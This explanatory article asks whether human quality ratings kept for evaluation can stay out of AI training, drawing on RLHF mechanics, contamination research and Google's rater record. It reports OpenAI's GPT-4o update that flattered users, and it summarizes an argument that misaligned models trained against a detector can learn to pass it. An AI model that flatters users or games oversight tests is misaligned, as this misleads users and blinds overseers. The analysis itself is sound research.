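# Can Human Quality Ratings Used for Evaluation Be Kept Out of AI Training?

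## What are human quality ratings, and why can the same rating test a model or train it?

A human quality rating is a person's recorded judgment of how good a machine's output is, such as a score for a chatbot's answer or a choice between two pages of search results. Search companies bought such judgments long before ChatGPT existed, and AI developers now buy them in very large numbers. A company can use ratings for evaluation, which means measuring how good a system is to inform a decision or a public claim, or for training, which changes the system. Some companies tell the public that they use their ratings only to measure quality and not to train the product, and Google's statements about its raters are the best-documented example. Such statements are hard to check because a rating suits both purposes equally well, and nobody can tell from the rating how it was used.

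### Who the raters are and what they record

Raters usually work for a contractor, often from home, and follow written guidelines. NPR's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023) reports Google's figure of 10,000 or more raters worldwide. They judged search results and advertisements on questions such as whether a search for "carrot cake recipe" brought up relevant pages, or whether an airfare advertisement appeared beside a story about a plane crash. Raters at one contractor, Appen, earned $14 to $14.50 an hour. In a 2025 survey for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, 160 American data workers named 28 vendors as their employers. Their job titles included search quality rater, AI trainer and LLM (large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) evaluator.

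The simplest rating is a score, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. In a side-by-side test, the rater compares two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the contractor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows him both sets of results. He ranks them by how well they serve the user and by the quality of the pages. In a rubric check, the rater marks each item on a list of quality criteria as met or not met. Some raters also rewrite poor answers into what they should have been.

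These ratings all measure quality as the guidelines define it, within the time raters have. Raters of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had instructions to grade some answers from "current knowledge or quick web search", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One practice example in the article concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug. A good grade under those rules means the answer looked right to a non-specialist after a quick check. One worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checks facts all day, with five minutes for each task.

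### Training, validation and test data

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They adjust the parameters on the training set, then compare several versions of the model on the validation set and keep the best. They leave the test set untouched until the end, when they use it to produce the score they report. Held-out ratings are ratings that a developer sets aside in this way, so that they play no part in building the system they will test.

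The division is needed because a model can reproduce an answer from its training data without being able to work out others like it. Suppose a test has 200 questions of a kind that the model solves 60 percent of the time, and 50 of them also appeared in its training data, with the answers. The model gets those 50 right from memory and works out 90 of the other 150, for a score of 70 percent. On new questions of the same kind, its score would fall to 60 percent. Researchers call it contamination when test material, or information derived from it, reaches a system before the test.

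Many rated tasks have no answer key to memorize, so a model trained on ratings learns the raters' taste instead. If the raters like short paragraphs and a confident tone, the model will produce more of both. It will then score better with the same raters, or with others who follow the same guidelines, even on prompts that never appeared in training. The higher score reflects a real improvement if the raters' taste matches what users need, but otherwise users gain nothing. Testing on new prompts alone won't show which has happened, because the learned taste carries over to them. Finding out requires raters with different guidelines, or some measure of what users got done.

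### How ratings train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects prompts and generates two or more answers to each with the current model.
2. Raters pick the better answer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its input is a prompt with an answer, and its output is a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.
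4. The chatbot generates answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In the last step, developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones raters judged, so without the penalty the chatbot can drift toward odd text that gets high scores it doesn't deserve. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimization.

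Human raters are slow and expensive, but a reward model can score millions of answers that no person reads. Companies can also measure quality with an autorater, a model that stands in for human raters. A company can build one by training a model on past ratings, or by giving a language model the rating guidelines and checking how often its ratings agree with people's. The same model can be both an autorater and a reward model, because both predict the rating a person would have given. The name depends on whether the company uses the scores for evaluation or training.

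### One record, two uses

Take a single record from a side-by-side comparison.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? |
| Answer A | About a week. |
| Answer B | What a great question! Hard-boiled eggs are a versatile food, and they generally keep for about a week. |
| Judgment | A is better |

Suppose answer A came from a new version of a chatbot and answer B from the current one. In an evaluation, this record counts as one vote. The company collects 1,000 such votes on different prompts, and 540 of them, including this one, favor the new version. Its win rate is 54 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The company may decide to release the new version based on that result, but the evaluation hasn't changed any parameters in either version.

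Now put the same record into the training set of a reward model. Say that the reward model starts out with a score of r_A = 0.2 for answer A and r_B = 0.5 for answer B, which is the wrong order. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a predicted probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference in scores is −0.3, so P is 0.43. The rater chose A, so the training algorithm computes the penalty as −ln P, which is 0.85 here. The penalty falls as r_A rises relative to r_B, so the algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise r_A relative to r_B. One record changes the scores very little, but after many passes over many records they might be 0.9 and −0.1, which gives a P of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.31. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

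The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the effect extends beyond questions about eggs. An answer about income tax that opens with "What a great question!" will tend to score lower too. When the developer then trains the chatbot against this reward model, the chatbot opens with compliments less often. The record has helped change the chatbot, although nobody put it into the chatbot's own training data.

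Other kinds of rating have the same double use:

| What the rater records | Use in evaluation | Use in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Average score of a version | Number for a reward model to predict |
| Side-by-side preference | Vote in a win rate | Training pair for a reward model |
| Rubric check | Share of criteria met | Reward for each criterion met |
| Edited answer | Measure of how much needed fixing | Example for the chatbot to imitate |

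Nothing in the egg record shows whether the company plans to use the rating for testing or training. Two answers from different versions of the model suggest a test, while two from the same version suggest training data. But a developer can also train on comparisons between versions, and a rating used in a test in March is still on file in June, when someone may want more training pairs.

### What raters hear about the use of their work

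Even if a rating record does not state its purpose, the people who make it might know. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes a rating project at OpenAI using leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors read what ChatGPT users have typed, sometimes whole conversations, summarize what they believe the user wants, then rate and critique a set of generated replies. The dashboard leaves out usernames but sometimes includes a summary of the user's past use of the chatbot. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, adds that reviewers look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy (flattering the user) and "AI-speak", and flag only obvious factual mistakes. Pay is above $50 an hour. One reviewer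 complained that the rules constantly shift and often contradict each other.

Published reports describe these ratings in terms of both training and testing. Cox writes that contractors are "training ChatGPT" to be less sycophantic, with the goal of better responses. Tech Times UK describes the same project as part of OpenAI's "evaluation process". Eight days after his first report, Cox published *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), which covers several OpenAI projects. Its headline describes the contractors as training the AI, while an internal document calls them "evaluators". "Improving the model", a phrase that recurs in this coverage, fits either use. Ratings that expose a condescending tone can improve ChatGPT if an engineer reads the averages and changes the approach, or if the ratings go into a reward model.

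Sources are equally loose in describing what Google's raters do. AWU-CWA and TechEquity put Gill's account of comparing two search algorithms under "Model Training", separate from "Model Evaluation", whereas Google's public liaison for search, quoted by NPR, called rater feedback "a key part of our evaluation process". Gill describes the task but doesn't say how his rankings are used, so the heading is weak evidence that they train anything. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, the search industry journalist Barry Schwartz (2026) equated the two jobs, writing that OpenAI does with AI trainers what Google does with quality raters.

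Many data workers know even less about their work than a job title would tell them. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) found that listings on the platforms that recruit them very commonly omit the final client and give the project a nickname. Workers often must also sign agreements not to discuss the work. One person who worked for Appen, on what turned out to be a supply chain for a US military unit, said the people in charge "were secretive about the ultimate goal". When Google's chatbot was called Bard, a contractor said that raters often did not "know what's going on", according to a Bloomberg report cited by Popular Science. These are scattered testimonies, several of them about data work other than rating, so they cannot show how many raters clearly understand what happens to their ratings.

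Companies cannot be sure that raters are giving their own honest judgments. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, and contractors told him that colleagues lose their jobs for using AI to do the work. When a rater pastes the task into a chatbot, the company unknowingly gets an autorater's output instead of a human rating. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Such votes do change a win rate only modestly. If honest raters would favor a new version 60 percent of the time, the figure falls to 59 percent when one rater in ten chooses at random, and to 58 percent when one in ten deliberately picks the worse answer. In training, the same bad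 votes become wrong labels for the reward model.

Turnover further limits what a rater can know. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote that seven projects on four platforms hired and fired her between February and April 2026. A rater who leaves a project after a few weeks can describe the task and the guidelines in detail but has no way of learning what the company does with her ratings a year later.

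## What would it mean to keep ratings out of training?

A company that says its ratings don't train its model might mean that it never fed the ratings to the model, or that nobody on the development team has seen them. Not feeding the ratings to the model is easy, but they can still shape it in many other ways. Hiding the ratings from the development team makes them nearly useless to that team.

### Four levels of separation

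Each level adds a condition to the one before:

- **Level 1:** the ratings are not training examples for the model itself.
- **Level 2:** the ratings also do not train or tune any other model or filter that shapes the model's training.
- **Level 3:** the company also does not use the ratings for selection, which means choosing between versions, settings or data mixtures.
- **Level 4:** in addition, nobody who decides how to build the model learns the results before it is final.

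A model is final when the company will no longer change its parameters or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. Each practice in the table that passes one level fails the next.

| Level | A practice that passes | A practice that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Votes train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training | The chatbot learns to imitate answers that raters rewrote |
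| 2 | Raters compare ten versions and the company keeps the winner | Votes train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training |
| 3 | The head of training sees a weekly chart of ratings but follows a plan fixed in advance | Raters compare ten versions and the company keeps the winner |
| 4 | A contractor withholds all results until the model is final | The head of training sees a weekly chart of ratings but follows a plan fixed in advance |

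Level 1 is a very weak guarantee because it allows the vote about hard-boiled eggs to be used to train a reward model, even though the vote ends up changing how the chatbot opens its answers.

Level 3 forbids people from using the ratings in a certain way, and level 4 keeps them from knowing what they would need to do so. Similarly, drug trials hide from doctors which patients got the drug, because a doctor who knows may unintentionally treat those patients differently. The head of training may sincerely believe that the weekly chart had no effect on her, but neither she nor anyone else can be sure.

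Developers sometimes reach level 4 with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open language model, used one suite of benchmarks for development and a second suite whose scores the developers did not look at until later. They then tested saved copies of the model from each stage of training on the second suite, to see whether their decisions had worked only for the first. On average, the gains carried over. The first suite fails level 3 because the developers used it to make their choices, and the second passes level 4. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar reserve of four held-out benchmarks, each matched to one broad ability the developers wanted.

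So a level applies to a particular set of ratings and a particular model. One company can keep some ratings at level 4 while training on others, and ratings that were at level 4 for this year's model can become training examples for next year's.

### What a company can hold apart

A rating comes with a prompt, a rater and a set of guidelines. A company can keep the rating out of training and still use the same prompt, rater and guidelines to train a model.

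Suppose the company holds 1,000 votes at level 4, then buys 100,000 more to train a reward model. If the new votes cover the same prompts, the chatbot is trained on the test questions. If they come from the same people or follow the same guidelines, the chatbot learns the preferences used to score it. In every case, the company can truthfully say that it did not train any model on the original 1,000 votes.

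Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, made similar distinctions for benchmarks. A model may have been trained on the labels, the text that annotators labeled, or the annotators' guidelines. In their view, training on the test labels invalidates the test completely, but a model trained on the guidelines also has an advantage over one that wasn't. Guidelines are often public even when the data is not, so they can end up in a model's web training data without anyone having decided to include them.

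*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes and argues that a private test set closes only one of them, exposure to the test items. The model may still have trained on the items' source documents, or on later news of how a predicted event turned out. It may have learned the pattern that the items follow. It may also find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. Neither list includes the rater, which is a serious gap for human ratings. The rater is probably missing because most benchmark items have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who marks them.

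Training data can share patterns with a test even when the test items are kept out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 reports a score on a semi-private set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic had not trained the model on that set, but it had trained the model on the benchmark's public puzzles, which are of the same type. Anthropic first wrote that it had used only the public training set, then corrected this to say that it had also used the public test set, so even a developer can misdescribe its own model's training data.

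Whether a company can fairly use the same guidelines for training and evaluation depends on what it claims. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the claimed ability. A company that claims only that its chatbot follows the guidelines can fairly train on them. If it claims that users get better answers, sharing the guidelines is a problem wherever they are wrong about what users need.

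### Why useful ratings influence the model

There is a simple argument that no company can have both useful ratings and full separation during development:

1. An evaluation during development is useful only if its result can change what developers do.
2. What developers do changes the released model.
3. So ratings that are useful during development influence the released model.

Ratings "influence" a released model, as the word is used here, if different ratings could have led to a different model. This can be true even if the team changed nothing in response to the ratings, for example if it continued because they were good and would have stopped if they had been bad.

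The first premise fits how developers describe their work. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, traces every training decision in the course to benchmark numbers, including which data mixture to use and which saved version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar decision about a real product. Before an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their response. Within days, OpenAI began rolling the update back because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback both as a new reward signal in training and as one of the measures in the pre-launch test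 with users. The test was therefore unlikely to catch the flattery, because it favored the same user preferences as the training, though this doesn't show that OpenAI used the same clicks for both.

The second premise has a gap. Developers can respond to a bad result without retraining, for example by postponing the launch or adding a warning. In its 2026 report on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with some safety issues by changing the system prompt of its Claude website. Such a change affects what users get without changing the model's parameters. The argument therefore doesn't cover some useful ratings if "the released model" means only the parameters, but it does cover them if the phrase means the product people use, which is what most readers of a company statement care about.

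So level 4 holds only for ratings whose results arrive after the model is final. Those results can still influence its successor. Anthropic added that it was working to address the same safety issues in training for future releases. This influence also spreads between companies. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that every published model carries some information about the tests it did well on, and that later models inherit it. They imagine an expert who knew everything in the field up to the day the test was created, then slept until now. Only such a person is independent of the test. Even a common training technique is suspect if it appeared after that day, because it may have become popular by improving scores on similar tests.

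In 2025, after reading Anthropic's report on Claude 4, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that Anthropic reserve some tests for the final version of a model. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training. He was discussing alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the same reasoning applies to ratings. He also saw a difficulty: if the model fails, the developers will presumably try to fix it, and the test will then guide development after all. A co-author of the report replied, "We didn't have a completely strict train-test separation", since the team had not deliberately ignored any test until the end. The co-author was not worried, because the team kept track of which tests had fed into training and gave more weight to the others. This practice is sensible but falls short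 of level 4.

### Objections to the argument

A company could reply that ratings can influence a model without being used to train it. The best case for this comes from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Suppose that only 10 percent of training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, misaligned models may learn to pass it too, which would leave the chance of ending up with an aligned model near 10 percent.

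Rejecting bad versions can do much less damage to a test than training on it, so a company at level 2 has a real advantage over one at level 1. But the 50 percent figure assumes that developers try ideas at random. The post concedes that they usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that this can lead to overfitting, where the model suits the test better than the task. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a clean division between training on a test and using it to reject versions, partly because ordinary training objectives already overlap with what the tests measure. Even if rejecting versions doesn't count as training, the ratings still affect the resulting model.

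Even the word is less secure than it looks. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes training, validation and testing data much as developers do. Ratings used for selection would be validation data, so the company's distinction survives. California's disclosure law draws the line elsewhere. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines training a generative AI system to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning" by the developer. Under that definition, even level 4 ratings seem to count as data used to train. The law is in force, though xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has asked a federal appeals court to block its enforcement against the company. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

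Another objection is that a pass or fail carries very little information. This one is largely right, and the mathematics shows how far it goes. A developer who has seen k pass/fail results can have ended up with at most 2^k different models, one for each possible sequence of results. Take a test of N prompts, chosen at random, that the company reuses for every version. With 95 percent confidence, the final model's score on the test exceeds its true score by no more than

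√((k · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For 1,000 prompts, the limit is 3.9 points with no earlier results, 4.3 points after one and 9.2 points after twenty. These are worst-case limits, not estimates of the usual gain from selection. Arora and Zhang applied the same kind of reasoning to ResNet-152, a well-known image recognition model. They estimated that 426 bits, equivalent to 426 pass/fail results, would be enough to tell their sleeping expert how to rebuild it. The model's error was 4.49 percent on 50,000 test images, and their limit for its error on new images was 7.39 percent.

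A company that runs one final test and reveals only pass or fail therefore keeps its score almost intact. It still fails level 4 if developers resume work after learning the result. Reusing the test also weakens the protection. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated testing on held-out data can easily lead to overfitting when each new attempt depends on earlier results. The calculation also assumes that developers see only the verdict, and they learn far more than one bit if they also read the failed answers.

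Some companies may collect ratings only to inform customers or shareholders, not to guide developers, and the first premise doesn't apply to those ratings. OpenAI had some evaluations of roughly this kind before the GPT-4o update. Its tests for hallucination and deception were "used more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". In the same post, OpenAI promised to start treating both problems as reasons to block a launch. To use ratings only for reporting, a company must be willing to see bad results and not act on them, which is hard to keep up and often not what users would want.

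The argument is weakest when someone outside the company acts on the ratings. A hospital might hire its own raters to compare three finished chatbots and buy one. The ratings help the hospital choose without changing any of the models. A regulator could also test a finished model to decide whether the company may sell it. Level 4 ratings can therefore have a practical use, though not for the people building the model. The separation ends if the hospital or regulator explains a refusal and the company revises the model in response. Even without an explanation, lost sales may influence the next version.

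### Two hard cases

Suppose an engineer reads 50 badly rated answers, notices that the chatbot gives drug doses without asking the patient's age, and writes new training examples in which it asks. Level 1 holds because the ratings are not in those examples, and level 2 holds because the ratings have not been used to train another model or filter. Level 3 fails because she used the ratings to choose a data mixture with the new examples over one without them, even though she never compared two versions. If she copies the 50 prompts into her examples, she also contaminates the test, even though the ratings stay out of the training data.

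The old test can no longer measure her fix fairly, even if the fix is excellent. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) reports a similar problem with small language models and automatic scores. The developers had built their internal tests from sources closely related to the skills they wanted to measure, then added sources of the same kind to the training data. The internal tests overestimated scores on private tests by 5.6 to 7.1 points for every released model, and they ranked two training recipes in the wrong order. The ranking error is weak evidence because the difference between the recipes on the private tests could have been due to chance. The overestimate is stronger evidence, though some of it may have occurred because the private tests were harder.

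The engineer can't repair her test by removing the 50 bad answers. If all 1,000 answers averaged 4.0 out of 5 and those 50 averaged 1.5, the remaining 950 average 4.13 before she has fixed anything. She would do better to split the prompts at random before anyone reads the answers, then read the answers in one half and score new versions only on the other. That keeps her close reading from biasing the score, but using the score to choose a version would still fail level 3.

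In the other case, a team adds a data source, sees the ratings fall and drops the source. This is selection, so it fails level 3. It is less clear whether it passes level 2, because dropping a source also filters the data based on the ratings. With one source, the team gets one yes-or-no answer from the ratings. With 200 sources, each kept or dropped according to its effect on the ratings, the team gets up to 200 answers, and the result starts to resemble a trained filter.

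A workable rule is that level 2 fails once the ratings have produced something that judges new data by itself. An example is a program that learns from the ratings which kinds of web page to discard, then applies that lesson to millions of pages that no rater or engineer has seen. Level 2 still holds when a person drops one source, or even 200, because those decisions apply only to those sources.

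## What does the Google record show?

Google has told the public for years that its search raters do not directly affect rankings. In September 2025, a US court found that Google trains some of its ranking models partly on scores from human raters. Both can be true only if "directly" means something much narrower than most readers would assume. Google has made a similar denial about the people who rate answers from Gemini, its AI chatbot, and the court's findings don't settle whether that denial is true.

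### How Google Search uses ratings to measure quality

Google's search raters mainly use two scales, which their handbook, *General Guidelines* (2025), covers in some 180 pages. Page quality, from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose. The purpose doesn't affect the score as long as it helps people, so a humor page can score as high as an encyclopedia page. Needs met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how useful a result is for a particular search. An excellent guide to growing tomatoes has high page quality but fails to meet the needs of someone who searched for corn.

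Google pools ratings into an information satisfaction score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how good the results are across many searches. Suppose raters judge ten results for each of 300 searches, each of the 3,000 judgments becomes a number from 0 to 100, and the score is their plain average. A real formula would probably give more weight to results near the top of the page. If one rating changes from 0 to 100, the average rises by only 0.03 points. If a new version of the search engine improves a tenth of the results by 20 points each, the average rises by 2 points.

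Google also tests proposed changes with side-by-side comparisons like the ones Gill described. Sullivan (2020), Google's public liaison for search, wrote in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* that each test uses a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches. The raters review every page in both sets of results and research the reputation of the sites and authors. For a recipe, for example, they might check whether the author has cooking credentials.

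Google then tries many changes on a small share of real users, usually starting at 0.1 percent, and measures what they click on and how often they give up. Senior engineers and data scientists review the results before a launch. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives the number of tests in 2023, and Sullivan gave the equivalent figures for 2019.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
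| Search quality tests with raters | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments with raters | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Experiments on live traffic | more than 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Launches | about 3,600 | 4,781 |

The numbers of both kinds of rater test nearly doubled in four years, while the number of live experiments hardly changed. Google says it doesn't launch a change unless it can show that the change makes things better for people. So it openly uses ratings to select which changes to launch, which rules out level 3 separation for Search. It remains unclear whether Google also uses the ratings to train anything.

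### What Google told raters and the public

Before the current argument about AI training began, Google told raters that their ratings "do not directly impact" its search results. It added this statement when it prepared a public version of its rater guidelines, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release*. In the earlier text, Google had told raters only that it would use their ratings to evaluate search quality. In Google's *General Guidelines* (2019), the passage on the purpose of rating omits the denial and again mentions only evaluation.

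Sullivan brought the denial back in August 2020, under the heading "Ratings are not used directly for search ranking". He wrote that the web has hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages, which people could never repeatedly evaluate in full, so ratings of individual pages would be "a poor signal" for ranking. In aggregate, he wrote, the ratings help Google measure how well its systems work.

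Two months later, Google put the same point into the guidelines. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update breaks down dictionary and encyclopedia results* (2020) reproduces Google's log of changes, which first lists a note clarifying that ratings don't directly affect the order of results. In the new passage of its *General Guidelines* (2020), Google told raters, "Your ratings will not directly affect" how a particular page appears, and said it would instead use them to measure how well search algorithms were performing. A rater who read this had good reason to think that measurement was the only use.

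By July 2022, Google had changed the passage in two ways. It replaced "Your ratings will not directly affect" with "No single rating can directly impact", which is weaker because it does not rule out an effect from many ratings together. It also added a second use for ratings after the sentence about measurement. Google's *General Guidelines* (2022) says that ratings improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results for different searches". The wording is the same in Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) and in the September 2025 edition.

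Google did not draw attention to the difference. In its log for July 2022, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022), Google mentioned "refreshed language" to match a new overview of the guidelines. That overview, Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2022), applies the denial to a single rater as well as a single rating.

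The sentence about examples is ambiguous, so it doesn't prove that Google trains on ratings. In machine learning, an "example" is usually an item of training data, and Google lists this use separately from measurement. But an engineer can also learn from an example by reading it and working out what went wrong. Google may have chosen the wording for readers who don't care about the difference.

Google's shorter public statements usually leave out the second use. In November 2023, Google (2023) reminded website owners that raters help evaluate its ranking systems and that their ratings "don't directly influence ranking". The page with the 2023 test counts has a similar denial and adds only that ratings help Google "benchmark" its results. A Google help page goes slightly further, saying that raters also "help us categorize information to improve our systems", for instance by recording a page's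 language or what is important on it.

### What the antitrust case revealed

The best evidence about training comes from an antitrust lawsuit. In 2020, the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and in 2024 they won. When the court was choosing remedies, the plaintiffs wanted Google to share data with competitors, including the data behind some of its ranking models, so the court had to establish what that data was.

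The US Department of Justice's exhibit *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes of a conversation between Kim, lawyers and an expert witness on Google's side. Kim described how Google builds its signals, the measurements of a page or search that feed into ranking. According to the notes, Google takes relevant data and "performs a regression" for most signals. The data can include page content, users' clicks and "label data from human raters".

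Regression means choosing the numbers in a formula so that its output fits the data as closely as possible. Kim mentioned the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula that predicted the rater's choice between two answers about eggs uses the same curve. Suppose Google wants a signal based on how many independent sites link to a page, and raters find 20 percent of pages with one link helpful and 80 percent of pages with three. A sigmoid fitted to these ratings reaches 0.5 at two links. If stricter raters had found only 10 percent and 50 percent helpful, the curve would reach 0.5 at three links, and every page with two links, including pages no rater has opened, would score 0.25 instead of 0.5.

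If Google fits its signals to quality ratings in this way, it is training on them, even though the resulting formula is far simpler than a language model. But the notes don't prove that Google does this. They summarize a call and are not sworn testimony. They list rater labels as one example of relevant data but don't identify which signals use them. The labels might not even be quality ratings, since raters also record facts such as a page's language, according to Google's help page.

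The court's more specific finding concerns RankEmbed, a ranking model, and a later version called RankEmbedBERT. According to the US Department of Justice's exhibit *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), RankEmbed turns a search into one list of numbers and each page into another. It then multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and a higher total means a better match.

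Real lists are long, but two numbers are enough for an example. The search "can you freeze carrot cake" might become (0.6, 0.8). A carrot cake recipe that becomes (0.8, 0.6) would total (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96. A guide to freezing cakes that becomes (0.28, 0.96) would total about 0.94, so the recipe would rank first. If raters scored the guide higher than the recipe, a typical training method would adjust the model's parameters until the guide ranked first. As with the reward model and the eggs, the change would also affect other results, and a guide to freezing banana bread would probably rise in similar searches.

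In its *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2, 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that these models "rely on two main sources of data". One is a share of 70 days of search logs (the percentage is redacted in the public version). The other is scores from human raters, which Google also uses to measure the quality of its unpaid search results.

This is strong evidence because it comes from Google's own side. Both passages cite testimony that Nayak, Google's vice president of search, gave at the 2023 liability trial. Google had some reason to stress data other than clicks, because the plaintiffs argued that its vast supply of clicks gave it an unfair advantage. But it's hard to see why a senior executive would invent a source of training data under oath.

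Nayak called RankEmbedBERT "one of those very strong impact things" and said it particularly helped with unusual searches. The court found that the RankEmbed models had directly contributed to Google's lead in quality over its competitors. Neither statement shows how much of the gain came from the ratings and how much from the search logs.

The record doesn't show how many scores Google trains on, or whether it holds out others for testing. Neither side had much reason to establish this, because the plaintiffs conceded that Google would not have to hand over the raters' scores, and the court ordered it to share only the click-and-query data. The passages on RankEmbed also don't give a date when Google began using the scores this way, so the 2020 guidelines may have been accurate when Google wrote them. The court did establish that Google trains RankEmbed itself on some ratings, so those ratings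 fail even level 1 for that model.

### "No single rating"

In the reading most favorable to Google, "directly" rules out what website owners fear, which is that a rater who dislikes their page can push it down the results. Sullivan addressed this fear in a series of posts in August 2020, which Search Engine Roundtable collected. He wrote that if raters searched for tomatoes and got only corn, Google would try to improve its systems to return tomatoes, and would not demote an individual corn page.

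On this reading, Google's statements seem largely accurate. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that Google looks up a page's rating when it ranks the page. RankEmbed uses the same parameters to score pages that raters have rated and pages they have never seen. Models often fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, however, so a page in the training data might gain or lose a little from its own rating. Still, a website owner can be fairly confident that one hostile rater can't ruin her ranking.

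The "no single rating" statement would also be true if Google trained on every rating it had, so it doesn't show whether Google trains on its ratings. One vote among 100,000 barely changes a reward model, and the same is true of almost any single item in a large training set. But the 100,000 votes together determine what the reward model learns.

Google's explanation of why it doesn't rank by rating has a similar gap. The guidelines say that ranking by rating would not be feasible, because "humans could never individually rate each page on the open web". That is a good reason not to sort pages by a table of ratings, but it is no reason to avoid training on ratings, since training lets a company apply a limited number of human judgments to billions of other pages.

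The favorable reading also doesn't excuse the omission in Google's shorter statements. By 2022, Google's guidelines told raters that their work supplied examples as well as measurements. Website owners who read the public page on search testing would learn that ratings served as a benchmark, but not that they supplied examples. Google didn't conceal this, since the guidelines are public, but few people who read a one-line denial will check it against a handbook of more than 160 pages.

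In May 2026, John Mueller of Google wrote that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable, which quoted him, replied that they are a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. The court's findings suggest a closer link between the guidelines and ranking. Raters probably follow the guidelines when they produce the scores that train RankEmbed, and if so, the model learns to favor what the guidelines recommend. Mueller is still right that nobody can work out a page's position by reading the guidelines, because ranking depends on many other signals.

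### What Google says about Gemini raters

Google has used almost the same words about a different group of workers. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate Gemini's answers, had told them to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. Instead, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google responded that raters also judge style and format, which don't require special knowledge. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate are "a helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work.

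Google's statement covered more than Gemini. Google first said that raters perform many tasks "across many different Google products and platforms", then made its claim about "the ratings they provide". If that includes search raters, the claim is hard to reconcile with what Nayak had said in court the year before, because RankEmbed is an algorithm that Google trains on raters' scores. The statement can be accurate only if training on a rating doesn't count as a direct impact, or if Google meant a narrower group of raters than its words suggest.

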